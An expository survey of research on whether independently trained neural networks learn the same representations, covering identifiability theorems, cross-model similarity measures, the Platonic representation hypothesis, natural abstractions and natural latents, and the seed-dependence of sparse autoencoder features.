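
The same researchers tested the two measures with distillation, in which one network (the student) learns to reproduce the predictions of another (the teacher). They used SUB, a set of synthetic bird images labelled with one of 33 classes and one of 33 attributes, such as a particular crest colour. The teacher, which had ten-dimensional embeddings, learned to predict both the class and the attribute. The students learned only from the teacher's class predictions. Some minimized the KL divergence, and others the squared or absolute difference between logits. The researchers then trained linear probes to read the attributes from the embeddings.

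| Network | Accuracy on classes | Accuracy of probes on attributes | Mean canonical correlation with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 91% | 92% | – |
| Student, KL divergence | 93% | 6% | 0.42 |
| Student, absolute logit difference | 92% | 75% | 0.99 |
| Student, squared logit difference | 92% | 72% | 0.99 |

The KL students classified the birds slightly better than their teachers, but their embeddings had lost almost all the linearly readable information about attributes. Guessing would give 3%. The students' class accuracy alone would not reveal this loss.

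The comparison doesn't fully isolate the choice of measure, because on this dataset the students trained on logits also ended up closer to the teacher in KL divergence than the KL students did. Part of the KL students' failure may therefore come from how well training works with each objective, rather than from the solutions that a low KL divergence allows. Matching logits could also be harmful if a teacher's scores for unlikely labels are mostly noise. Nielsen and colleagues have not yet tried the method on language models.

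They also point out that other researchers have observed linear similarity between networks trained with cross-entropy, even though the loss only weakly guarantees it. They suggest that something else, such as the early phase of training, may contribute. If so, training would again be narrowing the choice among solutions that the loss hardly distinguishes.

### Language models with the same loss and different behaviour

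Rare events cause the same difficulty for a network's behaviour. In *Position* (2024), Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues argue that good average predictions on new text cannot explain some of the most useful abilities of language models. To illustrate this, they trained small transformers on strings made of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. These strings obey two rules: the counts match, and no a follows a b. They gave the networks prompts that broke the second rule, such as one beginning with "abaa", and checked whether the completed strings still had as many a's as b's.

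Such prompts have zero probability in the training data, so the training loss does not constrain how a network continues them. To show that networks can continue them differently and still reach an equally low loss, the researchers trained two further groups with an extra objective on these prompts. One group learned to complete them with unequal counts and the other with equal counts.

| Training | Loss on normal strings | Impossible prompts completed with equal counts | Range across runs |
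|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0215 | 44% | 34–63% |
| Extra examples with unequal counts | 0.0223 | 0% | 0% |
| Extra examples with equal counts | 0.0199 | 83% | 63–100% |

The loss was nearly the same in all three groups. Reizinger and colleagues attribute the 44% to inductive biases, since nothing in the loss favours it and untrained networks score zero. Ordinary training reached neither extreme, so the experiment also supports the view that training selects among equally good solutions. But it did not select consistently, as runs ranged from about a third to almost two-thirds.

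Linear identifiability doesn't fix this, because two networks that make equal predictions only on strings that occur in the data have linearly related embeddings only for those strings.

Real text rarely has a probability of exactly zero, so Reizinger and colleagues define a weaker notion. A property of a distribution p is ε-non-identifiable if some distribution q lacks the property even though KL(p‖q) is at most ε. Their example is in-context learning, the ability to work out a task from examples in the prompt. They start with a theoretical model that provably has this ability once a prompt contains enough examples. Then, for prompts with a given number of examples, they change only the probabilities of the two most likely answers, making the wrong one the most likely.

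Prompts with this structure become exponentially rarer as the number of examples grows, because a separator has to appear at every required position. If each separator has a probability of at most 0.1, a prompt with ten of them has a probability of at most one in ten billion. A model changed to always answer such prompts wrongly therefore adds less than a ten-billionth to the KL divergence. Its loss is almost as low as possible, though nobody would expect training to produce it.

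Reizinger and colleagues compare inductive biases to a prior distribution over the equally good models, and want researchers to study which of these models training is likely to reach. They add that non-identifiability may be useful if the loss describes people's goals badly and the bias happens to favour the behaviour people want.

### Earlier layers

People who want to understand or edit a network often work with its earlier layers, which the linear theorem doesn't cover. The layers after these are nonlinear and can undo nonlinear changes, as a generative model's decoder can. Nelson and colleagues address this by limiting how much the later layers may distort distances.

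Let r(x) be the representation in some hidden layer and let t be the rest of the network, so the output is t(r(x)). If a second run computes the same outputs from its own parts r′ and t′, then t(r(x)) = t′(r′(x)). Applying t and then undoing t′ therefore maps the first run's hidden layer to the second's. If t and t′ both preserve small distances exactly, this map can only rotate, reflect and shift the hidden layer, as in Horan and colleagues' argument about images.

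The first theorem of Nelson and colleagues allows some distortion. Suppose the rest of the network may stretch or shrink small distances by a factor of at most 1 + L. Then, after the best rigid transformation, the two hidden layers differ by at most

ε = c√(2L + L²)Δ,

where the constants c and Δ don't depend on the network. The square root makes the bound demanding. It multiplies the constants by 0.46 if L is 0.1 and still by 0.14 if L is 0.01. A tenfold reduction in distortion therefore improves the bound only about threefold.

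Their second theorem addresses the remaining rotation with whitening (making the coordinates uncorrelated with variance 1) followed by ICA. If the representations of two runs match within ε up to a linear map, these steps make them match within Kε + K′ε², up to the order and signs of their coordinates. After whitening, the two runs have nearly the same distribution up to rotation, so ICA finds nearly the same axes in both. K and K′ depend on the covariance of the representation and on the measure of non-Gaussianity that ICA uses. As before, ICA needs a representation that is not Gaussian.

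This theorem also applies to the final layer of a language model, where it could remove most of the ambiguity that linear identifiability leaves. In practice, independent component analysis (ICA) has recovered only part of the possible agreement between pretrained networks. Even where networks agree, the theorem doesn't show that their shared solution is correct.

### Checking the conditions

We can test the diversity condition for a given network by calculating whether its unembeddings and embeddings span all M dimensions. It is harder to establish that two networks make equal predictions, because comparing them on test data shows little about rare inputs, and the comparison also has to include improbable labels.

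The limit on distortion is even harder to verify, and Nelson and colleagues say empirical tests are difficult. Measuring how much a network stretches distances around a sample of inputs can reveal a large distortion, but it can't rule one out elsewhere. A limit calculated from the weights quickly becomes too large to be very useful. In one of their experiments, the decoder had three layers with orthogonal weights, which preserve distances, so only the activation functions could distort them. These functions left positive values unchanged and multiplied negative values by a leak α between 0 and 1. The guaranteed limit on the distortion factor was 1/α³, which is already 8 when α is 0.5. For the ordinary ReLU, α is 0 and there is no finite limit.

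Classifiers raise a further problem because they have to discard information. If the later layers map two different pictures of a truck to nearly the same output, they shrink the distance between the two pictures almost to zero, and L becomes very large. The theorem is better suited to autoencoders, whose decoders have to keep different images apart. Nelson and colleagues point out that several popular regularization methods push the singular values of a network's Jacobian towards 1, which is a reason to expect moderate distortion in some networks. But the theorem requires a limit on distortion that holds across the whole representation, and this tendency doesn't guarantee one.

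## How much do independently trained networks share?

Because the conditions behind the theorems are hard to check, researchers also compare trained networks directly. They give two networks the same inputs, record the features each computes, and test how well the two sets match. The result depends heavily on what counts as a match.

### From shared neighbours to shared coordinates

The table lists five kinds of agreement, roughly from weak to strong. Rotations here include reflections and shifts.

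| Kind of agreement | What can still differ | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|
| Every input has the same nearest neighbours | The distances themselves | Neighbour overlap |
| Same features up to an invertible linear map | Distances, neighbours and axes | Error after the best linear map |
| Same distances up to one overall scale | Scale and axes | CKA |
| Same features up to a rotation | Axes | Error after the best rotation |
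| Same individual coordinates | Order and signs of the coordinates | Error after matching coordinates one to one |

If the coordinates of two networks match, their features also match up to a rotation, so all distances are equal and every input has the same neighbours. Matching distances is almost the same condition as matching up to a rotation, because when all the distances in two sets of points are proportional, a rotation and a change of scale will lay one set over the other.

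The linear map doesn't fit neatly into this order. Requiring a linear map is a weaker condition than requiring a rotation, but it doesn't guarantee shared neighbours, because stretching one direction can change which inputs are closest.

Shared neighbours don't guarantee similar distances either. Suppose every distance in one network is the square root of the corresponding distance in a second. Each input has the same neighbours in both, but distances of 1 and 9 in the second network are 1 and 3 in the first. Shi and colleagues prove that two representations can rank all distances identically and still have a CKA near zero, if the inputs vary along few directions relative to the number of inputs.

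A researcher could read shared factors directly from the networks only if the networks' coordinates matched. With any weaker agreement, the researcher would need a further analysis, such as ICA, to choose the axes. Matching coordinates could still be the wrong ones, like the PCA components in the room with two lamps.

### Two runs that differ only in the seed

Nelson and colleagues measured several of these kinds of agreement on pretrained networks. They compared two copies of Pythia-160M, a language model with 160 million parameters, and two copies of ResNet-18, an image classifier. The copies in each pair had the same architecture, loss and training data. They also compared two pairs of masked autoencoders, which learn to fill in hidden patches of an image, and the networks in one of these pairs differed in size.

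For Pythia and ResNet, the researchers took the features from the last layer before the output. They fitted a map from one network's features to the other's and averaged the distance between the mapped features and the second network's actual features. The table gives this error as a fraction of the largest distance between any two inputs. Matching coordinates allows reordering and sign flips, and the rotation includes an overall change of scale.

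| Pair | Matching coordinates | Rotation | Linear map | ICA, then matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.219 | 0.150 | 0.131 | 0.202 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.382 | 0.206 | 0.175 | 0.312 |
| Masked autoencoders, pair A | 0.197 | 0.109 | 0.036 | 0.145 |
| Masked autoencoders, pair B | 0.218 | 0.104 | 0.048 | 0.175 |

The gap between the first two columns measures how much of the disagreement comes from the choice of axes. Suppose two runs on the lamp's sensors learned the same features except for a 45-degree rotation. The best rotation would reduce the error to zero, but the best matching of coordinates would still misplace each input by 77% of its distance from the centre.

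Rotation lowers the error by 32% for the Pythia pair and by 46% for the ResNet pair, so a substantial part of the apparent disagreement between coordinates is the same structure described along different axes. Training did not select the same coordinates in both runs, so someone who knew what coordinate 5 does in one copy couldn't rely on finding a counterpart in the other.

For the masked autoencoders, a linear map removes most of the error that remains after rotation, so the two networks had mainly stretched the same features differently. For Pythia, the linear map helps only a little. According to the theorem of Roeder and colleagues, language models that make identical predictions should match perfectly after a linear map. Nelson and colleagues call the observed match excellent, but the Pythia error of 0.131 is more than three times the best masked-autoencoder error. This may be because,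 in practice, copies of a language model don't make identical predictions, especially about improbable tokens.

ICA chooses each network's axes without using the other network. It closed 25% of the gap between matching and rotation for Pythia, 40% for ResNet, and 59% and 38% for the masked autoencoders. This is evidence that the two runs share some non-Gaussian structure in their features, but the matching is still well short of the near-perfect matching that the theory predicts under ideal conditions.

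These errors are easier to compare within a row than to judge on their own, because Nelson and colleagues give no error for a pair of unrelated networks. A few extreme inputs can also inflate the largest distance, which makes every error in the row look small. All the features come from the models' training data, so the table doesn't show how well the matches hold for new inputs. A linear map is also more flexible than a rotation, so it would fit somewhat better even if the networks shared nothing beyond what a rotation captures.

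### Whether single units recur

Researchers have to compare a network's own axes with random ones to find out whether its axes are completely arbitrary, because a gap between matching and rotation doesn't show that they are.

Researchers have been interested in single units for about as long as they have studied shared representations. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) mentions methods that Yixuan Li and co-workers proposed in 2016 for matching individual neurons across networks. It also mentions the "Rosetta neurons" of Dravid and co-workers, which respond to similar visual concepts in several vision models with different architectures, tasks and training data. These examples show that some units recur across networks, but not how typical those units are.

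*Soft Matching Distance* (2023) tests two rival hypotheses about what independently trained networks share. Under the "arbitrary basis" hypothesis, networks may learn the same space with randomly rotated axes. Under the "convergent basis" hypothesis, their individual units also come to respond alike. The paper compared image networks that differed in seed, architecture or training data while gradually changing the axes. The networks' own axes matched better than chance, which supports the convergent basis hypothesis.

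De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, ran a similar test on 12 language models from six families. They recorded each model's residual stream while it processed 627 sentences. For every unit in one model, they used some of the sentences to find the most strongly correlated unit in another model, then measured the pair's correlation on the remaining sentences. They repeated the procedure after randomly rotating one model's features. Because a rotation preserves distances, any drop in the correlation must come from the change of axes.

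With Pythia-160M as the reference, the average correlation was 0.27 for the models' own axes and 0.25 for random ones. The difference was tiny but positive in all 12 pairs. The models' own axes matched much less closely than the best rotation the researchers could find. They therefore call the axes "partially canonical".

A correlation of 0.27 means that one unit explains about 7% of the variation in its best match. Most of this correlation remains after a random rotation, because it comes from the overall shape of the two spaces and from picking the best match among many units. The two Pythia-160M models that differed only in their seeds scored higher, at 0.30, but rotation lowered their score by about as much as it did for other pairs. Sharing an architecture and training data therefore made the spaces more alike, but did not make their axes noticeably more alike.

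De Varda and colleagues also followed pairs of Pythia models with different seeds through training, at five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Before training, the models' own axes had an average advantage of 0.003 over random axes, which could be chance. By the end, the advantage had grown to 0.014, and most of that growth came after the first 30,000 of 143,000 steps. So the architecture contributes little by itself, and training slowly produces the shared preference.

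This is direct evidence that training selects axes, and does so partly in the same way in different networks. Similar data could explain why two networks learn similar distances, but not why their own axes match better than rotated ones. Adam's bias toward coordinate axes is a plausible explanation, though it wouldn't by itself make different networks put the same features on those axes. De Varda and colleagues suggest that Adam may let a coordinate of the residual stream depend mostly on a few hidden units inside the layers. If those units respond alike in different networks, the coordinate would too. They haven't tested this explanation.

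The effect may be stronger outside language. According to de Varda and colleagues, Khosla and co-workers found in 2026 that the axes of vision and audio networks also match better than random ones, and come much closer than those of language models to the match achieved by the best possible rotation. It is unclear why language models differ. Extreme values can distort such tests, so de Varda and colleagues excluded the first token of every sentence, and sometimes the last. In most models, these tokens had features many times larger than the rest, which had exaggerated the result.

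### Images, text and the Platonic hypothesis

The best-known claim about agreement is the Platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola proposed in 2024. They argued that as networks grow and learn from more data, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality. This would apply even to networks that differ in much more than their random seed, such as one trained on images and another on text. If that is right, the details of training hardly affect which of the equivalent solutions it reaches.

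Their main experiment used 1,024 images from Wikipedia with captions. A vision model processed the images and a language model processed the captions. For each image–caption pair, the researchers found the k = 10 nearest neighbours according to each model and calculated the share that both lists had in common:

overlap = (number of shared neighbours) / k.

An overlap of 1 means all the neighbours agree. Random lists would have an overlap of about 10/1,023, or 0.01. Huh and co-workers found that the overlap rose as language models became better at predicting text, but they saw only a weak trend with CKA.

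The evidence is weaker than the claim. Shi and colleagues point out that the theoretical argument for the hypothesis is about idealized learners that agree on all distances. The experiment measured shared neighbours, a much weaker form of agreement.

### Scores that grow with the size of the network

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) argue in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that part of the apparent convergence comes from the similarity measures. Some scores rise with network size even when two representations are unrelated.

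CKA has this problem because wide representations can match by chance. Shi and colleagues give a formula for its average value after someone shuffles the captions so that they no longer belong to their images:

average CKA = √(r_A r_B) / (m − 1),

where m is the number of inputs, and r_A and r_B are the effective dimensions of the two representations, roughly the number of directions in which each varies. With 1,024 inputs, two representations that vary equally in 100 directions have an average CKA of 0.10. With 300 directions each, it is 0.29. Neighbour overlap stays at k/(m − 1) whatever the dimension.

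Depth can also inflate the reported similarity between networks. Researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the highest score, which tends to rise by chance as the number of comparisons grows. Two 12-layer networks require 144 comparisons, while networks with 24 and 32 layers require 768.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling the pairs many times and repeating the whole calculation, including the search for the best layers. This gives a threshold c that unrelated representations rarely exceed. If s is the real score and 1 is its maximum, the calibrated score is

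(s − c) / (1 − c),

or zero if s is below c. After this correction, the trend towards higher CKA in larger models largely disappeared, but neighbour overlap between images and text remained significant. The agreement didn't extend to the distances between neighbours. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, which says that networks converge only on which inputs are near which.

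The correction can change the conclusion. Suppose a small model scores 0.30 with a threshold of 0.10, and a large model scores 0.40 with a threshold of 0.30. The calibrated scores are 0.22 and 0.14, so the small model now ranks first. The order reverses because the large model's score is only 0.10 higher, while its threshold is 0.20 higher.

Shi and colleagues found this pattern in real models. They compared language models with 17 vision models and calculated the rank correlation between CKA and language model size, which is 1 if CKA always rises with size and −1 if it always falls.

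| Language-model family | Trend before calibration | Trend after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend persisted only in the Pythia family, where the raw score grew faster than the threshold. When Shi and colleagues used a fixed layer instead of searching for the best one, the calibrated trend kept its original direction in all four families. They conclude that convergence beyond neighbourhoods remains an open question.

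This reopens the question but doesn't settle it in favour of the Platonic hypothesis. The LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA families had only three sizes each, too few to establish a trend. The result also depends on how researchers prepare the features. Huh and colleagues limited extreme values before scaling each feature vector to unit length. At the middle layers of BLOOMZ, this gave trends of 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for neighbour overlap. When Shi and colleagues left out the limit, the trends became −1.00 and −0.92.

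Switching to a different measure may also add less evidence than it seems to. For example, You and co-workers compared minimum spanning trees, the shortest sets of links that connect all the inputs, and took their growing overlap as a sign of shared global structure. Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the shared links joined an input to its nearest neighbour, so comparing spanning trees mostly repeats the evidence from neighbour overlap.

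### Agreement that fades in larger samples

Koepke and colleagues question the neighbour evidence. In a collection of only 1,024 images, an image's nearest neighbour may not be very similar to it, so two models can agree because the collection contains nothing closer. With a million images, the models could make different but reasonable matches. A vision model might match a photograph of a car to one of another car in the same pose, while a language model matches the photograph's caption to one about the same make of car.

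To test this, Koepke and colleagues kept the original 1,024 queries and enlarged the collection in which the models looked for neighbours. The share of neighbours that a vision model and a language model had in common at k = 10 fell from 0.135 in the original collection to 0.008 in one of 15 million. At k = 1 it fell from 0.058 to 0.001. The chance level fell even faster, so the remaining overlap is still far above chance, but it is also far below the full overlap that identical representations would have at any collection size.

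The overlap stayed stable when k grew in proportion to the collection. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the models share broad categories but arrange the items within them differently, and that neither stronger language models nor more detailed captions removed this difference. They also found that the original trend levels off for recent language models.

Shi and colleagues extended the comparison to networks that differ only in their seeds. They used sets of 256 to 16,384 captioned photographs and always looked for ten neighbours. Between vision and language models, the median overlap fell from 0.091 to 0.0085 as the sets grew. The table gives the median slope b for each type of pair, where the overlap changes in proportion to m^b for m images. The last column, calculated from the slopes, shows how much of the overlap remains after the 64-fold increase in images.

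| Pair | Pairs tested | Slope | Overlap that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Pythia-410M models with different seeds | 4 | −0.01 | 96% |
| Two vision models | 10 | −0.21 | 42% |
| A vision model and a language model | 15 | −0.57 | 9% |
| Chance | – | −1.00 | 2% |

Different training runs of one language model agree about close neighbours nearly as well as about distant ones. Training therefore selects consistently at a fine scale in this model, although the Pythia-160M results suggest that this consistency doesn't extend to the axes. The overlap between runs could still be low, since a flat slope means only that it hardly shrinks at finer scales.

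The fall for vision and language models is at least partly due to the change in scale. As the set grows, the ten nearest neighbours lie closer to each image, so the test becomes stricter. When Shi and colleagues compared overlaps at the same ratio of k to m, the medians for k = 10 and k = 100 differed by at most 4%. This agrees with Koepke and colleagues' finding that the shared structure is coarse.

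If both networks only divided the images into the same two equal groups, and otherwise chose each image's ten neighbours at random, the overlap would be 10/127, or 0.079, with 256 images. That is close to the observed 0.091. But with 16,384 images it would be only 0.0012, a seventh of what Shi and colleagues found. With sixteen groups, the overlap would be 0.0098 in the large set, close to the observed value, but 0.67 in the small one. No single division into equal groups fits both results. The networks seem to agree weakly at several levels of detail instead of sharing one set of categories.

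Another test gives a similar result. Shi and colleagues describe a method by Schnaus and co-workers that matches images to captions using only the geometry of the two spaces, without any known pairs. On average, 15% of the candidates ranked ahead of the correct partner. Random guessing would give 50%, so the spaces share some geometry. For CLIP, which learns from images and captions together, the figure was 0.06%.

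### Other reasons for agreement

Networks could agree because they learn about the same world, as proposed in the Platonic hypothesis, or because they share some part of their training setup. Two Pythia models with different seeds share their training text, architecture, objective and optimizer. Their agreement shows that this combination consistently selects similar solutions, but not which part of it is responsible.

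Architecture seems to matter less than one might expect for the weak agreement on axes. De Varda and colleagues included Mamba, which processes text without a transformer's attention heads, and its results were similar. Architecture is harder to rule out as an influence on overall geometry, because the pairs of networks with the most similar architectures were usually trained on the most similar data.

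The objective can also decide how far agreement goes. Shi and colleagues analysed contrastive learning, which places related inputs close together and unrelated ones far apart. In a simplified model with a finite number of inputs, they compared two common contrastive objectives, InfoNCE and the spectral loss. They proved that with enough data, the learners rank all distances in the same order but don't learn the same distances. If D is a squared distance under InfoNCE, the corresponding squared distance under the spectral loss is

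2(1 − e^(−D/2t)),

where t is a setting called the temperature. With t = 0.5, squared distances of 1 and 2 become 1.26 and 1.73. The learners agree on every neighbour, but more data will never make their CKA reach 1.

In simulations of this model, none of 96 pairs agreed on the order of the distances among eight test inputs with up to 268 million examples, but 94 of 96 did with 17 billion. Real networks did worse. When Shi and colleagues trained networks with the two objectives on 500,000 small images each, all 64 pairs failed the test for agreement even on neighbours. So learning from the same kind of images doesn't guarantee even this weak form of agreement when the objectives differ. The formula also doesn't describe pretrained vision and language models well. After Shi and colleagues allowed for a shift and a change of scale, an increasing curve explained almost none of the remaining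 difference between the two models' distances.

Shared data is the hardest explanation to rule out. Captions describe what people notice in images, so a language model learns from text that already reflects human categories. The tests also pair each image with only one caption. When Koepke and colleagues allowed several valid captions for an image, or several images for a caption, the overlap fell. They see this partly as a limitation of the measure, which counts a reasonable alternative as an error.

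Some critics think no similarity score could establish the philosophical part of the hypothesis. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that such scores don't determine what a representation is about, so a chance correlation might be mistaken for a shared representation of reality. It suggests that a stronger version of the hypothesis would also require examining how networks use their representations in particular tasks.

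## Would the shared factors be human concepts?

Two networks could agree on every coordinate and still use quantities that no person has a word for. However, in his 2021 post *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, AI alignment researcher John Wentworth hypothesizes that a "wide variety of cognitive architectures" will learn "approximately the same high-level abstract objects/concepts", and that people typically use these concepts too. An abstraction here is a summary that leaves out most of the detail. For example, a gear's rotation speed summarizes nearly everything about the gear that affects the rest of the machine, because noise soon wipes out the effects of individual atoms. Wentworth therefore expects many different learners to learn such summaries. If he is right, people could tell an AI what they want in terms of concepts it already has.

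Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023), in *Natural Abstractions*, broke the hypothesis into separate claims. Three of them matter here:

- Out of all the information available, most learners keep roughly the same small part.
- They divide this information into the same variables.
- People use those variables too.

Learners can keep the same information but divide it differently. One might track a gear's rotation speed and temperature, while another tracks the sum and difference of the two, in suitable units. Chan and colleagues note that any small patch of the gear reveals these mixtures as well as it reveals speed and temperature. Wentworth answers that natural abstractions are approximately discrete, so no other natural abstraction lies arbitrarily close to rotation speed. He argues that people could not learn a word from a few examples if they had to consider every possible mixture. This is good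 evidence that people share a way of dividing the world, but because people also have similar brains, it is weaker evidence about how neural networks divide it.

### A theorem about translation

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, turned part of the hypothesis into a theorem. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who give a pair of observations X₁ and X₂ the same probability distribution but explain it with different latent variables. A latent variable Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

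- Mediation: for any given value of Λ, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so Λ accounts for everything they have in common.
- Redundancy: either observation alone determines Λ, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

In an example from *Natural Latents: The Concepts*, one person draws random green and purple lines and sends only the green ones to a friend, who adds new purple lines at random. The green lines are a natural latent for the two pictures because both pictures show them and the pictures have nothing else in common.

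The theorem assumes that each agent's latent mediates between the observations. Alice can then be certain that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural.

Suppose Alice's latent is natural. For any given value of Bob's latent, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. But both equal Alice's latent, and a quantity can be independent of itself only if it is constant. Each value of Bob's latent therefore allows only one value of Alice's. Conversely, suppose Alice's latent is a function of every latent Bob might use. Bob could use X₁, because X₁ and X₂ are independent once X₁ is fixed, and he could use X₂ for the same reason. Alice's latent must therefore be a function of each observation alone, which is the redundancy condition.

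The theorem still holds approximately when its conditions are only approximately met. Wentworth and Lorell consider two batches of 1,000 tosses of a coin whose probability of heads could be anything from 0 to 1. The second batch nearly always shows whether heads or tails was more common in the first, leaving 0.058 bits of uncertainty on average. The theorem guarantees that knowing the coin's true probability of heads would leave at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which was more common in the first batch.

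Natural latents don't always exist. The readings of the lamp's two sensors have a correlation of 0.6, but whatever the first reading is, the second could take any value. The only quantities that can be computed exactly from each reading alone are constants, and a constant can't explain the correlation, so the two readings have no exact natural latent.

The theorem restricts the latent variable, and its conditions don't involve architectures, optimizers or any other part of training. Wentworth and Lorell suggest why training might favour natural latents. Any other mediator contains at least as much information as the natural latent, so a system with limited capacity might keep only the natural one. A natural latent also contains everything that each observation reveals on its own, which would suit a system that may lose some of its inputs. They offer these as intuitions, and the theorem doesn't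 show that any network learns a natural latent.

### Relabelling position and size

A natural latent can still mix factors that people would separate. Suppose two cameras photograph a white square on a dark table. The square has one of eight positions and one of eight sizes, both numbered from 0 to 7, and all 64 combinations are equally likely. Each photograph clearly shows the position and size and has its own random noise. The pair (position, size) is therefore a natural latent for the two photographs.

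Now replace the position p and the size s with

a = p + s and b = p + 2s,

subtracting 8 as often as necessary to get a number from 0 to 7. A square with p = 3 and s = 5 has a = 0 and b = 5. Moving it one step changes these to 1 and 6, and enlarging it by one step instead changes them to 1 and 7. Each new coordinate mixes position and size, yet a and b are independent and uniform, just as p and s were.

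The pair (a, b) is also a natural latent. It determines p and s, since s = b − a and p = 2a − b (adding or subtracting 8 where necessary), so the photographs are still independent given a and b. Anyone who can work out p and s from one photograph can also work out a and b. The same argument applies to every one-to-one relabelling of the 64 combinations, and there are about 10⁸⁹ of these. Requiring the two conditions to hold only approximately doesn't narrow the choice, because relabelling leaves the errors in both unchanged. Wentworth and Lorell claim only that two natural latents are isomorphic, meaning that each is a function of the other.

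The theorem therefore supports the claim that learners keep the same information, but not that they divide it into the same variables. Like the 2019 theorem, it allows entangled alternatives. It does restrict the natural latent by excluding the noise in each photograph.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee that anyone can find the translation in practice. For the square, a dictionary with 64 entries is enough. But Chan and colleagues point out that some one-to-one functions, such as those used in cryptography, are easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse. Two latents related by such a function contain the same information, but in practice only one of them can be translated into the other.

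### What would fix the split

Position and size can be separated if each is a natural latent for its own set of observations. Suppose two light meters measure only how much of the table is white, and two distance sensors measure only how far the square's centre is from the edge. All four instruments have small, independent errors. Size is a natural latent for the light meters, but a is not, because a light reading leaves all eight values of a equally likely. Position is a natural latent for the distance sensors in the same way.

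Applying the theorem to each pair of instruments gives position and size separately, each up to a relabelling of its values. The eight sizes could still have code numbers in any order, so the theorem doesn't recover the idea that one square is larger than another.

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation develops this idea for models with many latent variables. A large enough part of the set of observations that a latent influences should reveal that latent. According to the informal account in *Research Directions in Condensation*, if two models meet the theory's conditions and their latents influence sufficiently different sets of observations, the latents should match one to one. If the sets are too similar, each latent in one model can still be inferred from a small group of latents in the other.

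If the observations are whole photographs, position and size influence exactly the same observations, so condensation treats them as one latent. Eisenstat's own examples use the biases of dice as latents, and he would like less artificial ones. He also sees reasons to doubt that the colours at different points of a natural scene meet the strict conditions. For instance, a tree and one of its branches influence overlapping parts of a picture.

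Another approach compares different classes of observations. Zheng and colleagues (2025) show in *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* that hidden concepts are identifiable if the classes are sufficiently diverse, without assumptions about the type of concept or the form of the generative model. The classes provide extra information about the factors, as auxiliary variables do in nonlinear ICA.

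All these results depend on what counts as a separate observation. *Condensation and Relevance* explains that natural latents and condensation both start from a few variables that the agents already agree on. Chan and colleagues show how much this matters using the example of two particles that are always on the same side of a starting point. The particles' positions share information, because each reveals which side the other is on. But physicists could also describe the particles by their centre of mass and the distance between them, and these two quantities might share no information. Similarly, the lamp's sensor readings are correlated, but their sum and difference are independent.

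A defender of the hypothesis can reply that physical processes act locally, so it is more reasonable to group nearby things than distant ones. This seems right for many everyday objects, but it gives no reason to treat position and size as separate factors, since both belong to the same object in the same place.

### Do people share one set of concepts?

The hypothesis also requires people to use the variables on which networks agree, but people don't all use the same variables. A commenter on Wentworth's post, citing Hutchins (1995), describes how traditional Polynesian navigators sailing between two islands imagine a third and track its position against the stars. Some Western anthropologists took this third island for an emergency refuge, though sometimes it didn't exist. The navigators had extreme difficulty with maps drawn from above. On a known route, the direction of the third island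 and the distance travelled can each be calculated from the other, so the two groups had much the same information, but they struggled to translate between their ways of representing it.

Another commenter expects the hypothesis to work better for trees than for justice, because justice depends partly on human social instincts. Wentworth replies that different needs lead people to use different natural abstractions, so people on a tropical island may have no concept of snow. But he claims that two people who do have the concept won't have slightly different versions of it. Chan and colleagues add that, on this view, a general learner could pick up any natural abstraction once it became relevant, unless it was too complex.

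A more cautious position in the same discussion is that abstractions can be useful without being unique. A network might learn many useful abstractions, including the human ones, and people would then need a way to pick out the human ones.

### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers often search for readable variables with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE describes a network's activations, the numbers in one of its layers, with a much larger set of latents, only a few of which are active at a time. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the reasoning behind this design is that a layer may represent more features than it has coordinates, but a sparse description can still separate them if each input involves only a few.

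The encoder turns the activations h into latent values zⱼ, and the decoder adds up directions dⱼ of length 1 in proportion to those values. A common training loss is

‖h − Σⱼ zⱼdⱼ‖² + λ Σⱼ |zⱼ|.

The first term measures reconstruction error, and the second, an L1 penalty, keeps most latents at zero. A newer type, the TopK SAE, instead keeps only the k largest latents for each input.

The penalty depends on which axes the latents use, so it can favor one solution over a rotated version of it. Suppose two features have perpendicular directions and never occur together. If each latent follows one feature, an input with one feature at strength 1 has a penalty of 1. If the latents are at 45 degrees to the features, the same input needs two values of 0.71, for a penalty of 1.41. But if the features always occur together at strength 1, separate latents give a penalty of 2 and a single latent along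 the diagonal gives only 1.41, so the penalty favors merging them. *From Approximation to Emergence* states more generally that, without further assumptions, reconstruction can't reliably separate features that always occur together.

Some researchers hoped that SAEs would list all of a network's features, and that people might even be able to use the list to check that the network will never lie. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested whether the list depends on the SAE's random seed. They trained two TopK SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, on the same layer of Pythia-160M, using the same eight billion tokens in the same order. The SAEs differed only in their starting weights.

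They then matched the latents one to one to maximize the average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They did this separately for the encoder and decoder directions. A latent counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of the latents qualified. For an SAE with 131,000 latents trained on the larger model Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

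The threshold is fairly lenient, because two directions with a similarity of 0.7 are about 46 degrees apart. But the similarities fell into two clusters, one high and one low, so the result doesn't depend entirely on where Paulo and Belrose set the threshold.

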